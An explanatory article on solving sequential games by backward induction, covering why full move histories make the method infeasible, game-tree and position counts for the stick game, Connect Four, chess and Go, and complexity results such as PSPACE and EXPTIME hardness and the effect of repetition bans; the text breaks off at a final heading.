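# Solving sequential games by backward induction: why full histories make it infeasible, and how histories are compressed

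## Sequential games, histories and backward induction

Backward induction is a method for solving sequential games, in which the players move one after another. Chess, haggling over a price and a firm's choice whether to enter a rival's market are all sequential games. The method starts with the last decisions that anyone could face, finds the best move at each, replaces the decision with its result, and works back step by step to the opening move. It yields a solution for any sequential game with a finite length and finitely many moves in which the players see everything that happens. But in its plain form it visits every sequence of moves that the rules allow, and the number of sequences usually grows exponentially with the length of the game. Game theorists, economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for something smaller to use in place of the full sequence, such as the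 position on a chessboard, and have asked when the replacement leaves the solution unchanged.

### The parts of a game

A small game, called the stick game here, illustrates most of the definitions. Five sticks lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two sticks, and whoever takes the last stick wins. This is a short version of the children's game "21". Larsson and Saha (2024), in *A Brief Conversation About Subtraction Games*, trace this family of games to the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli, who described a version between 1496 and 1508.

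Game theorists write such a game in *extensive form*, as a tree. The tree starts at the root, where the first player moves. Each branch out of a point is an available move, and each end point has a payoff for every player. In the stick game, two branches leave the root, "take one" and "take two". Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines the same game without a drawing, by specifying the players, the set of move sequences that can end the game, a rule for whose turn it is after each partial sequence, and each player's ranking of the endings.

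A *history* is the sequence of all moves so far, including chance moves such as the roll of a die. In the stick game, "one, two" is the history in which the first player took one stick and the second took two. Before anyone has moved, the history is empty. A history that ends the game is a *complete play*, for example "two, two, one". Exactly one path leads from the root to each point of a tree, so points and histories match one to one. A *position* is only the current state of the game, here the number of sticks left and whose turn it is. The histories "one, two" and "two, one" lead to different points of the tree but the same position, with two sticks left and the first player to move.

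A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player a move, or probabilities over moves, for every situation the player can distinguish. In a game without hidden information, these situations are all the histories after which it is the player's turn, including those the strategy itself rules out. A first player who plans to open by taking two will never face the history "one, one", but the strategy must still include a move for it. Bonanno (2015) gives two interpretations of these extra moves. They may cover slips in carrying out the plan, or they may represent the opponent's beliefs about what the player would do. In the stick game, the first player moves after six histories and has a real choice at four of them, and so has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies that involve no randomising. The second player has eight.

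The *subgame* after a history is the part of the game that remains once that history has occurred. The subgame after "two", for instance, starts with three sticks and the second player to move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

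Bonanno illustrates the difference with a monopolist and a rival who could enter the market. If the rival stays out, the monopolist earns $5 million and the rival earns $1 million. If the rival enters, the monopolist can start a price war, which leaves both with nothing, or share the market, which gives each $2 million. "Stay out" together with "fight any entry" is a Nash equilibrium, because the rival would earn less by entering and the monopolist never has to carry out the threat. But once the rival has entered, the monopolist earns nothing by fighting and $2 million by sharing, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the rival enters and the monopolist shares.

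A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is the other's loss, and its *value* is the result when both play their best. The stick game is zero-sum if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the solution below shows that its value to the first player is +1.

In games with hidden information, an *information set* is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a miniature poker in which two players each get one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. A player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so those two deals lie in one information set. The game has 24 histories at which a player must act, grouped into 12 information sets of two. *Perfect recall* means that players never forget what they once knew or did. For example, a player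 who checked with the Queen and now faces a bet still knows both the card and the check. Formally, any two histories in one information set must contain the same sequence of that player's own moves.

### The procedure

Backward induction applies directly to finite games without hidden information. It labels histories with payoffs, starting from the complete plays.

1. Write each player's payoff beside every complete play.
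2. Find an unlabelled history all of whose possible next moves lead to labelled histories.
3. If a player moves there, pick the move that leads to the highest payoff for that player, and copy the label it leads to. If chance moves there, write the average of the labels that follow, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the empty history has a label. The picked moves, one for each history at which a player acts, make up the players' strategies.

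One of Osborne's small trees shows backward induction with payoffs that are not zero-sum. Player 1 can stop, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, with payoffs (3, 1), or hand the move back, and then player 1 chooses between (1, 2) and (0, 0). At this last decision player 1 picks (1, 2). Player 2 would therefore get 2 from handing the move back and 1 from stopping, so player 2 hands it back. Player 1 would then get 1 from continuing and 2 from stopping, so player 1 stops at the first move and the payoffs are (2, 0). Both players would prefer (3, 1), but no subgame-perfect equilibrium leads there, because player 2 would hand the move back instead of stopping.

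The procedure looks at one move at a time. This suffices because, in a finite game, a player who cannot gain by changing any single move cannot gain by changing several together. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, use this "one deviation property" to prove that the possible runs of backward induction produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. There can be several runs because of ties in step 3. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player claims a whole percentage of some good and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the first player claims 100, the second gets nothing either way. The first player therefore claims 100 if the second would accept that, and 99 otherwise. Without ties of this sort there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

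In a zero-sum game, ties don't affect the value, because when one player is indifferent between two results, so is the other. Backward induction then needs only one number per history. The value of history h to the first player, v(h), is that player's payoff if h is a complete play. Otherwise, v(h) is the largest value among the histories one move longer if the first player is to move, and the smallest if the second player is. Computer scientists call this the minimax algorithm.

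The same labelling proves that if a two-player game can end only in a win or a loss, one player can force a win from the start, because every history, including the empty one, is labelled a win for one of the players. If draws are possible, there is a third case, in which each player can guarantee at least a draw. Bonanno noted in 2015 that nobody knew which case held for chess.

The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Textbooks often credit the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997) showed in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that he argued instead from the idea that a player in a winning position can win without repeating any position. Harold Kuhn was the first to link Zermelo's name with induction, and Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, credits Kuhn's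 1953 paper with clarifying the method and raising its standing.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *Backward Induction* that a program can carry out the procedure in a single pass through the game tree, in time proportional to the tree's size. This takes little computation if the tree is small. Whether rational players would really follow backward induction is disputed. Robert Aumann proved that they would if their rationality is common knowledge, while others point to games where the prediction looks absurd. That dispute is separate from the subject here, which is how much computation the procedure requires.

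### The stick game solved

A string of digits can represent a history, so that 12 means "one, two". The stick game has 20 histories, of which eight are complete plays. The first player wins the four with an odd number of moves (11111, 122, 212 and 221), and the second player wins the other four, which have four moves each (1112, 1121, 1211 and 2111).

The labels show whether the player to move wins or loses under best play. After a complete play, the player who would move next has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last stick.

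| Sticks left | Histories | Number | Player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11111, 1112, 1121, 1211, 2111, 122, 212, 221 | 8 | has lost | none |
| 1 | 1111, 112, 121, 211, 22 | 5 | wins | take one |
| 2 | 111, 12, 21 | 3 | wins | take two |
| 3 | 11, 2 | 2 | loses | none |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | wins | take one |
| 5 | the empty history | 1 | wins | take two |

With one or two sticks left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because taking one leaves two, taking two leaves one, and the opponent wins from either. With four left, the player to move should take one, and with five, two, because each move leaves the opponent with three. The first player therefore wins the game by taking two sticks and then, whatever the second player does, taking all that remain. Ties occur only at the two histories with three sticks left, where both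 moves lose. Each tie can be broken in two ways, so there are four subgame-perfect equilibria, and the first player wins in all of them.

The pattern continues for larger heaps. Chang (2011), in *Combinatorial Game Theory*, shows that when players take one or two pieces of fruit per turn, the player to move loses exactly when the heap is a multiple of three. Taking one or two from a multiple of three never leaves another multiple of three, but from any other number a player can take the remainder on division by three and leave a multiple of three. The player who faces zero loses, and zero is a multiple of three. The winner answers one with two and two with one, so each pair of turns removes three pieces. The second player wins "21" this way.

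The table also repeats work. A heap of one stick appears after five different histories, a heap of two after three, and a heap of three after two, and each heap gets the same label every time. The label does not depend on whose turn it is. The second player faces three sticks after 2 and the first player faces them after 11, and whoever faces them loses. Six entries, one per heap size, would have been enough instead of twenty. In the University of Colorado's *Game Theory* (2015), a classroom worksheet on this game, students see the tree for two chips, draw the trees for three and four, and then switch to a chart by heap size.

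Bonanno solves a larger game of the same kind in the same way. Two players take turns naming a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. The French mathematician Bachet de Méziriac set a puzzle with the same target and permitted numbers in 1612. A player who must move at 89 can only leave a total from 90 to 99, from which the opponent can reach 100. By the same reasoning, the player to move also loses at 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player therefore wins by opening with 1 and answering every n with 11 − n. This solution needs only a list of running totals up to 100, whereas the game tree has 10,000 histories of length four alone.

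## How fast the number of histories grows

The five-stick game has 20 histories, ten positions and 24 strategies (16 for the first player and eight for the second). These counts grow at very different rates as a game gets longer. The number of histories determines how much work plain backward induction takes. If a solver can treat all the histories that reach the same position as one, the work depends on the number of positions instead. The number of strategies determines the size of the game's table, which has a row for each of one player's strategies and a column for each of the other's. Writers often confuse these counts, especially for chess.

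### Formulas for histories

Suppose that there are always b moves to choose from and that the game lasts exactly d turns. There is one empty history, there are b histories of length one, b² of length two, and so on up to the b^d complete plays. Call the total S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. Multiplying by b gives b + b² + … + b^(d+1), which is S without the 1 at the start and with b^(d+1) added at the end. So bS − S = b^(d+1) − 1, and

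S = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

With two moves per turn, ten turns give 2,047 histories, twenty give about two million and thirty about two billion. Each extra turn multiplies the total by roughly the number of moves per turn, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more turns if there are two moves per turn, and about two more if there are thirty.

In some games the players move simultaneously in each round and see each other's choices only when the round is over. If n players each choose among m moves, a round has m^n possible outcomes, and there are m^(nt) histories after t rounds. Doubling the number of players therefore increases the number of histories as much as doubling the number of rounds. With two moves per player, two players produce about a million histories in ten rounds, and five players produce about 10^15.

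The plays of the stick game differ in length, so it needs its own formula. Let H(n) be the number of histories with n sticks. Apart from the empty one, every history starts with "one", followed by a history of the game with n − 1 sticks, or with "two", followed by a history of the game with n − 2. Hence

H(n) = 1 + H(n − 1) + H(n − 2), with H(0) = 1 and H(1) = 2.

Adding 1 to both sides gives H(n) + 1 = [H(n − 1) + 1] + [H(n − 2) + 1]. The numbers H(n) + 1 therefore follow the rule of the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, …, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If F(n) is the nth number in the sequence, then H(0) + 1 = 2 = F(3) and H(1) + 1 = 3 = F(4), so H(n) = F(n + 3) − 1. For five sticks this gives 21 − 1 = 20, the correct count.

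Each extra stick increases the number of histories by about 62% but adds only one heap size. With 20 sticks there are 28,656 histories and 21 heap sizes. With 100 sticks there are about 1.5 × 10^21 histories and 101 heap sizes, or 200 positions if we also record whose turn it is. A program that visited a billion histories per second would take about 48,000 years to search the full 100-stick tree, but a person could fill in the list of 101 heap sizes by hand in a few minutes.

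### Strategies, and the cost of writing a solution down

A player who has b moves at each of k histories has b^k pure strategies, which are strategies without randomising. Since k grows exponentially with the length of the game, the number of strategies grows much faster than the number of histories.

When two players simultaneously choose between two moves, each round has 4 possible outcomes. If they play five rounds, there is 1 possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, then 16, 64 and 256, for a total of 341. A pure strategy picks one of the two moves at each history, so each player has 2^341 pure strategies, about 4.5 × 10^102. A sixth round raises the number of histories to 1,365 and the number of pure strategies to about 10^411.

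Backward induction solves one small game, with two moves per player, at each history instead of listing these strategies. It starts with the 256 histories before the last round, adds the resulting payoffs to those of the fourth round, solves the 64 games there, and continues to the start, for 341 small games in all. Because the players move at once, solving a small game means finding a Nash equilibrium instead of one player's best move. The one deviation property lets the solver settle the choices one at a time, so the work adds up across histories instead of multiplying.

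Computing a full subgame-perfect equilibrium requires visiting every history, unless the game has some regularity to exploit. Suppose a method skipped the payoffs of one complete play. Raising the last mover's payoff there far enough would make the move that leads to it the best one, and lowering it far enough would make that move a mistake. The method would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. A solver that needs only the value of a zero-sum game can skip some branches.

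The equilibrium is also long to write down, since it contains a move for every history at which someone acts. With b moves per turn, it has about one entry for every b histories in the tree, or half as many entries as histories when b is 2. Finding the game's value alone takes far less memory, because a program can follow one line of play to its end, back up a move, try the next, and keep only the results along the current line. But the program then has no record of what to do later in the game, so it must search again at every turn.

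A plan for one player is shorter because it can leave out the histories that the player's own moves rule out. Even so, in a game with 30 moves per turn and 80 turns, a complete plan for the first player needs about 4 × 10^57 entries. Solutions are short only when the game has a pattern, as in the stick game, where the rule "leave a multiple of three" replaces the list.

### Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, chess and Go

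The table compares four board games. The last column is the typical number of choices per move raised to the power of the typical game length. Most of the well-known figures come from this calculation.

| Game | Positions | Complete plays under the rules | Plays of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 (exact) | 255,168 (exact) | – |
| Connect Four | 4,531,985,219,092 (exact) | 8.3 × 10^28 (estimate) | 4.7 × 10^21 (rough estimate) |
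| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 (estimate) | 10^29,241 to 10^34,082 (estimated bounds) | 10^120 (rough estimate) |
| Go, 19 × 19 | 2.1 × 10^170 (exact) | more than 10^(10^100), at most 10^(10^171) (bounds) | 10^360 to 10^800 (rough estimates) |

Tic-tac-toe has at most 3^9 = 19,683 positions and 9! = 362,880 finished games. Both bounds are too high, because the first includes boards with five crosses and no noughts and the second ignores the fact that some games end early. Counting unfinished games too, tic-tac-toe has 549,946 histories, about 100 for each position. For example, a board with four crosses, four noughts and no completed line can arise in 4! × 4! = 576 orders.

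When different move orders lead to the same position, chess players call it a transposition. After each side has moved once, there are 400 possible move sequences and 400 positions. After one more move there are 8,902 sequences but only 5,362 positions. After ten moves, five by each side, there are about 69 trillion sequences and 85 billion positions, or about 800 sequences per position. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examines a chess variant with 960 possible starting arrangements of the pieces, and finds that the number of positions grows at almost the same rate from all of them.

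Nobody has counted the complete plays of Connect Four exactly, but Yong and Yong (2019) estimated the number by random sampling in *An estimation method for game complexity*. A program plays a game by choosing at random among the legal moves, and multiplies together the number of legal moves at each turn. A game with product X comes up with probability 1/X, so each possible game contributes X × 1/X = 1 to the expected product. The average product over many random games therefore estimates the number of possible games. Ten trials on tic-tac-toe, with 2,000 random games each, gave estimates from 248,988 to 260,562, close to the true number of 255,168. For Connect Four, 12 trials of 100 million games each gave an estimate of 8.34 × 10^28.

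The usual figure for Connect Four is about 10^21. Yong and Yong trace it to the computer scientist Victor Allis, who assumed 36 turns with four choices each, giving 4^36 ≈ 4.7 × 10^21. Allis was estimating the size of the search needed to find the game's value, based on games as people play them. Over all plays the rules allow, the average length is 41 of a possible 42 turns, because long games vastly outnumber short ones.

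The most famous estimate is for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) used data on master games, in which a player has about 30 legal moves for most of the game. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore allow 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves before someone resigns, so there are about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 ways to play. Without the rounding, the figure is 30^80, or about 1.5 × 10^118, which doesn't change the argument. Shannon called the estimate conservative because a machine would have to calculate on to checkmate.

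Shannon distinguished this number from the number of positions, which he put at about 10^43. He counted the ways of placing all 32 pieces on 64 squares, 64!/32!, and divided by (8!)² × (2!)^6 because each side's eight pawns are interchangeable, as are its two rooks, two knights and two bishops. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Shannon's 10^120 as positions that a search would examine and presents it as growth of the state space, although it counts histories. The survey then gives the number of legal positions as 10^47.

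*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives a better estimate. With help from others, Tromp built a numbered list of about 8.7 × 10^45 positions that includes every legal one, and drew two million at random. For each, they either constructed a game that reaches the position or proved that none exists. Just over 5% were legal, which implies about 4.82 × 10^44 legal positions, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 × 10^44.

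The rules allow far more chess games than Shannon's 10^120. Since 2014, a game has ended automatically in a draw once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. In *The longest possible chess game*, Labelle calculates that the longest game under this rule lasts 8,848.5 moves, or 17,697 turns. He argues that players cannot keep the average number of choices above 84.3 per turn, so there are at most 84.3^17,697 games, just under 10^34,082. The lower limit, 10^29,241, comes from a computer simulation of games that keep many moves available. Plain backward induction would visit all of these games, even though almost all of them are absurd.

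In Go, positions are easier to count than games. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, found the exact number of legal positions on the full board without listing them. It is about 1.2% of the 3^361 ways to leave each point empty or put a black or white stone on it. Their program fills the board point by point and stores only the stones along the edge of the filled part, how they connect, and whether they have an empty point next to them. Partial boards that match in these details can be completed in the same ways, so the program needs only the number of boards of each kind.

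Go has far more possible games than positions. Under the rules that Tromp and Farnebäck use, no board position may occur twice, so a game is a path through distinct positions. A 2 × 2 board has only 57 legal positions but 386,356,909,593 such games. For the full board, Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, constructed a family of more than 10^(10^100) games in which the players use part of the board as a counter so that no position repeats. These games are even further from ordinary play than the longest chess games. Estimates for ordinary play depend heavily on the assumed game length and number of choices per move. Assuming 150 moves with 250 choices each gives about 10^360 games, while Walraet mentions a common estimate of 10^800, from 400 moves with 100 choices each.

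### Time and storage

Connect Four has far fewer positions than histories. At a billion complete plays per second, a computer would need about 2.6 trillion years to go through all 8.3 × 10^28 of them. At a billion positions per second, it would visit all 4.5 trillion positions in 75 minutes. Real programs do more work per position. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, took 47 hours on one processor core, with 128 gigabytes of memory, to compute whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss.

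The finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes. Two bits are enough to record one of three results, so a plain list with an entry for each position would need about 1.1 terabytes. Böck's compressed format uses less than a sixth of a bit per position. A list with two bits for every complete play would fill about a quadrillion 20-terabyte drives.

Chess has about 10^32 times as many positions as Connect Four. Visiting each chess position once, at a billion per second, would take some 10^28 years. Going through Shannon's 10^120 variations would take far longer, about 3 × 10^106 years at the rate he assumed of one variation per microsecond. Shannon understated this when he wrote that the machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

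## What complexity theory proves about the cost

Backward induction takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, so it normally counts as fast when the input is the whole tree. But the input can instead be a position and a few lines of rules, from which a program could generate the tree. In chess on an n × n board, a position takes up a few bits per square, while the tree below it can grow exponentially or faster. Theorists have proved that no program that solves chess on boards of every size is fast relative to this shorter input.

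A huge tree doesn't by itself make a game hard. A stick game with 10^100 sticks has a tree that no computer could search, but the input is a number with only 101 digits. Those digits add up to 1, so the number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by three, and the first player wins by taking one stick. Nim, in which players take any number of objects from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last object wins, also has a shortcut. As Demaine and Hearn describe in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, the player to move loses exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are therefore lost for the player to move. A proof that a game is hard has to rule out every such shortcut, including undiscovered ones.

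### Five classes of problems

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the time or memory needed for the worst inputs grows with the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the length, such as its cube. Five classes matter here:

- P: problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
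- EXPTIME: problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial.
- EXPSPACE: problems that a program can solve with exponential memory.
- 2EXPTIME: problems that a program can solve in doubly exponential time, meaning 2 raised to an exponential.

Each class contains the ones above it. P lies inside PSPACE because a program can't fill more memory than it has time to write. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because s bits of memory have only 2^s possible contents. A program that repeats a state loops forever, so a program that halts must do so within roughly 2^s steps. The same two arguments, with exponentially larger limits on time and memory, cover the other classes.

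A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class.

Theorists have proved that P differs from EXPTIME. One proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program n characters long, run on its own text, answers "no" within 2^n steps. This can be decided in exponential time by running the program for 2^n steps. Suppose that some program M always decided it correctly in polynomial time. Padding M with blank lines makes its text long enough for M to finish within 2^n steps. If M then answers "no" about its own text, the right answer is "yes", and if it answers "yes", the right answer is "no". So M cannot exist, and the problem is in EXPTIME but not in P. Similar arguments show that PSPACE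 differs from EXPSPACE and EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME.

An EXPTIME-complete game therefore provably has no polynomial-time solution. PSPACE-completeness is weaker evidence, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, would also show that P differs from PSPACE, since NP lies between them. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026) that P versus NP is still open and that theorists have no good approach to it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in an earlier post, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the result gives no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

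Most theorists expect P and PSPACE to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems take, was refuted in autumn 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. His estimate was 97% before the refutation and 95% just after it.

### Short games and endless ones

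Othello on an n × n board lasts at most n² − 4 moves, because four discs are on the board at the start and each move fills a square. A depth-first search follows one line of play at a time. For each move in the current line, it stores the board, the next alternative to try and the best result so far. On the 8 × 8 board a line has at most 60 moves and a board fits into 16 bytes, so about a kilobyte is enough. The search would take an astronomical time, but its memory grows only as n⁴ as the board gets larger. The same method puts any game of polynomial length in PSPACE, provided that the players see everything and a program can quickly list the legal moves.

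Such games are often PSPACE-hard as well, because they can encode a game about a logical formula, and deciding who wins that game for an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete. Two players take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false. The first player wants the formula to come out true, and the second wants it false. For example, in "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃ or not x₄)", the players set x₁ to x₄ in order, so the first player sets x₁ and x₃ and the second sets x₂ and x₄. The first player wins by making x₃ true, which satisfies both brackets.

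Zhang (2019), in *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go*, turns this formula into a position in a variant of Go in which Black tries to capture every white stone. A white group flees along a corridor that forks once for each variable. Black chooses the branch at the forks for x₁ and x₃, and White chooses at those for x₂ and x₄. Black can keep the group from reaching safety and capture everything exactly when the formula is true. A program that solved such positions quickly would therefore also decide every such formula quickly. Iwata and Kasai proved Othello PSPACE-complete in 1994. Drop, Rin and van der Velde (2026), in *Quoridor is PSPACE-Complete*, proved the same for Quoridor, a board game from 1997, also starting from a formula game.

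Chess pieces can move back and forth, so on a large board the shortest win may take exponentially many moves, too many to store the current line of play in polynomial memory. A program can instead label positions as won or lost. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and either player may be to move, so an n × n board has at most 2 · 13^(n²) positions. The program starts from the checkmates and repeatedly labels every position whose winner follows from the existing labels. Positions that never get a label are draws. This takes exponential time, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

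The proof that endless games can be EXPTIME-hard goes back to work on "alternation" that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981. Write out a long computation as a table, with one row per step and one column per memory cell. Each entry depends only on three neighbouring entries in the row above. Two players argue about the result:

1. The first player claims that the final entry is "yes".
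2. To support a claim, the first player states what the three entries above it are.
3. The second player picks one of the three to dispute, and that entry becomes the new claim.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the top row, which is the input, and check the last claim against it.

If the original claim is true, the first player can tell the truth throughout and win. If it is false, at least one of the three supporting entries must be false, and the second player picks a false one each time. The players need to remember only the current claim and its place in the table, and a row number takes only n bits even when the table has 2^n rows. A small board can therefore record the state of an argument that lasts exponentially many turns.

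In 1979, Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra gave the first proofs that certain games are EXPTIME-complete. One of these games is Peek, played with a box of parallel plates with holes in them. One plate is fixed, and each of the others belongs to one player and has two possible positions. On each turn, a player slides one of their own plates or passes, and the first player to line up a hole through every plate wins. Each movable plate stores one bit, which its owner can change repeatedly.

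Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the same result for chess in 1981, using a version with one king per side and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. J. M. Robson proved it for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. The Go proof uses *ko*, a situation in which one player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately capture back. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, so the players can fight over a ko repeatedly. In Robson's positions, each ko represents a variable that is true while White holds it and false while Black does.

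| Game on an n × n board | Possible length of play | Class | Is there a polynomial-time solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | at most n² moves | PSPACE-complete | not if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Othello | at most n² − 4 moves | PSPACE-complete | not if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Checkers, with a polynomial limit on moves between captures | polynomial | PSPACE-complete | not if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Checkers, without a limit | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | no |
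| Chess, without a limit | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Go, Japanese rules | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | no |

The two rows for checkers differ only in a drawing rule. Modern chess has a similar rule, the automatic draw after 75 moves. If that limit grew polynomially with the board, every game would have polynomial length and the problem would be in PSPACE. The EXPTIME result therefore applies to chess without such a rule.

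### What a ban on repetition does

Labelling each position with a result works only if the result is the same however play reached that position. A ban on repeating positions can break this condition. Take a game with such a ban and four positions, S, A, B and X, in which a player who cannot move loses. From S the first player can move to A or B. From either one, the second player can only move to X, and the only move from X is to A. If play reached X through A, that move is banned and the first player loses. If play reached X through B, the first player moves to A, and the second player loses because the only move from A is back to X.

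If positions may repeat, play alternates between X and A forever and the game is a draw. If repeating a position is banned, the first player loses after S, A, X, because the only move from X is to A, which has already occurred. After S, B, X, the first player can move to A, and the second player then loses because the only move from A is back to X. The result therefore depends on the history, even though both sequences reach X with the same player to move.

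Pultr and Morris (1984), in *Prohibiting repetitions makes playing games substantially harder*, studied the effect of banning repetition when the input is a complete list of the positions and the moves between them. Without a ban, a program can label every position in time proportional to the length of the list, so the problem is in P. They showed that it becomes PSPACE-complete if players may not move to a position they have already moved to. A strategy based only on the current position is then no longer enough, because a winning player may have to look arbitrarily far back into the game and process what happened in arbitrarily complex ways.

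The state that replaces the history now has to include the set of positions already used. With n positions, there are up to 2^n sets and n possible current positions, so there are up to n × 2^n states. For 50 positions, that is up to 5.6 × 10^16 states to label instead of 50. The state still holds less information than the history, because it omits the order of earlier visits. If a move leads from every position to every other, 50 positions allow about 1.7 × 10^63 histories. Memory is not the obstacle, because a depth-first search has to store only one line of play at a time, and no line can be longer than n moves.

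The used positions make the game hard because they work as memory. Lichtenstein and Sipser relied on this in their proof that Go is PSPACE-hard, which uses a game called generalised geography as an intermediate step. Players take turns moving along arrows between points, never returning to a used point, and whoever cannot move loses. A formula is encoded by giving each variable a fork with a "true" branch and a "false" branch that rejoin afterwards. The players pass through all the forks in turn, and the used branches record the values they chose.

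Then the player who wants the formula false picks one of its brackets, and the other player picks a term in it that they claim is true. An arrow leads from that term back to the matching branch. If the term is true, the players have already used that branch, so the player who wants the formula false cannot move and loses. If the term is false, that player moves onto the unused branch. The only move from there is to the point where the branches rejoin, which the players have already used, so the player who made the false claim loses.

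A ban doesn't always have this effect. If players can follow the lines between points in either direction, the geography game is in P. A solver pairs up neighbouring points so that as few as possible remain single. If every such pairing includes the starting point, the first player wins by always moving to the partner of the current point, whatever the history. Otherwise the second player wins. But if the ban is on reusing lines instead of points, the undirected game is PSPACE-complete.

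### Repetition bans on a growing board

When the input is a board rather than a list of positions, the ban on repetition covers exponentially many positions. Robson (1984) showed in *Combinatorial games with exponential space complete decision problems* that certain EXPTIME-complete games become EXPSPACE-complete if no position may recur. The MIT lecture notes *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Demaine, Shen and Wu, 2014) list chess and checkers among these games. The same depth-first search as before shows that all of these games are in EXPSPACE. A play cannot have more moves than there are positions, so the current line of play, which is also the list of banned positions, fits into exponential memory.

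Robson's theorem implies that no program with polynomial memory can solve these games when repeated positions are banned, because PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE. Polynomial memory may be enough for chess without the ban, since nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME. Nobody has proved that the ban pushes the running time beyond exponential either, because EXPTIME and EXPSPACE might be equal.

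A different rule provably increases the time needed to solve a game. Demaine and colleagues describe formula games with two special variables, in which a player loses by repeating an earlier configuration unless both variables have changed since. Changing both makes old configurations available again, so play can last for many more moves than there are configurations. A solver then has to label combinations of the current configuration and the set of banned ones. There are doubly exponentially many of these combinations, and the games are 2EXPTIME-complete.

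The exact complexity class of Go under *superko*, the rule that no earlier whole-board position may recur, still appears to be unknown. Saffidine and colleagues point out in *Go Complexities* (2015) that the familiar claim that Go is EXPTIME-complete refers to Japanese rules. Superko is part of the Chinese rules as written, and it breaks both halves of Robson's proof, because labeling positions no longer suffices and players can no longer fight over the same kos indefinitely. The problem is still known to be PSPACE-hard, because Lichtenstein and Sipser's positions don't involve kos, and to be in EXPSPACE.

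Robson conjectured that superko Go is EXPSPACE-complete. Demaine and Hearn explain why the existing construction cannot show this. If only kos change, the players can reverse every move, and the game is undirected geography on an exponential number of positions. The pairing method solves it in time polynomial in that number, and so only exponential in the size of the board. A proof would need positions in which something other than kos keeps changing. Demaine and colleagues called the question open in 2014, and Zhang left it open for Kill-all Go in 2019. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026), the most recent work on the rule, solves particular small boards but doesn't determine the game's complexity class.

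### Hidden moves

Hidden information makes games harder to solve for a related reason. If a screen hides some of the opponent's plates in Peek, a player has to consider a set of possible positions, and 2^n positions have 2^(2^n) subsets. Demaine and colleagues report that formula games with partly hidden variables are 2EXPTIME-complete.

If a screen hides all of the opponent's plates, the complexity drops to EXPSPACE-complete. The player learns nothing during the game, so they can only follow a fixed list of moves. A program can test such a list in exponential memory by updating the set of possible positions after each move and checking whether the player wins in all of them. Saffidine and colleagues showed that the hardness results for ordinary Go carry over to a version in which players see only part of the board. These results also assume that the input is a short description of the game.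 When the input is the full tree, hidden information is much less of an obstacle, unless the players forget things they once knew.

### Boards of fixed size

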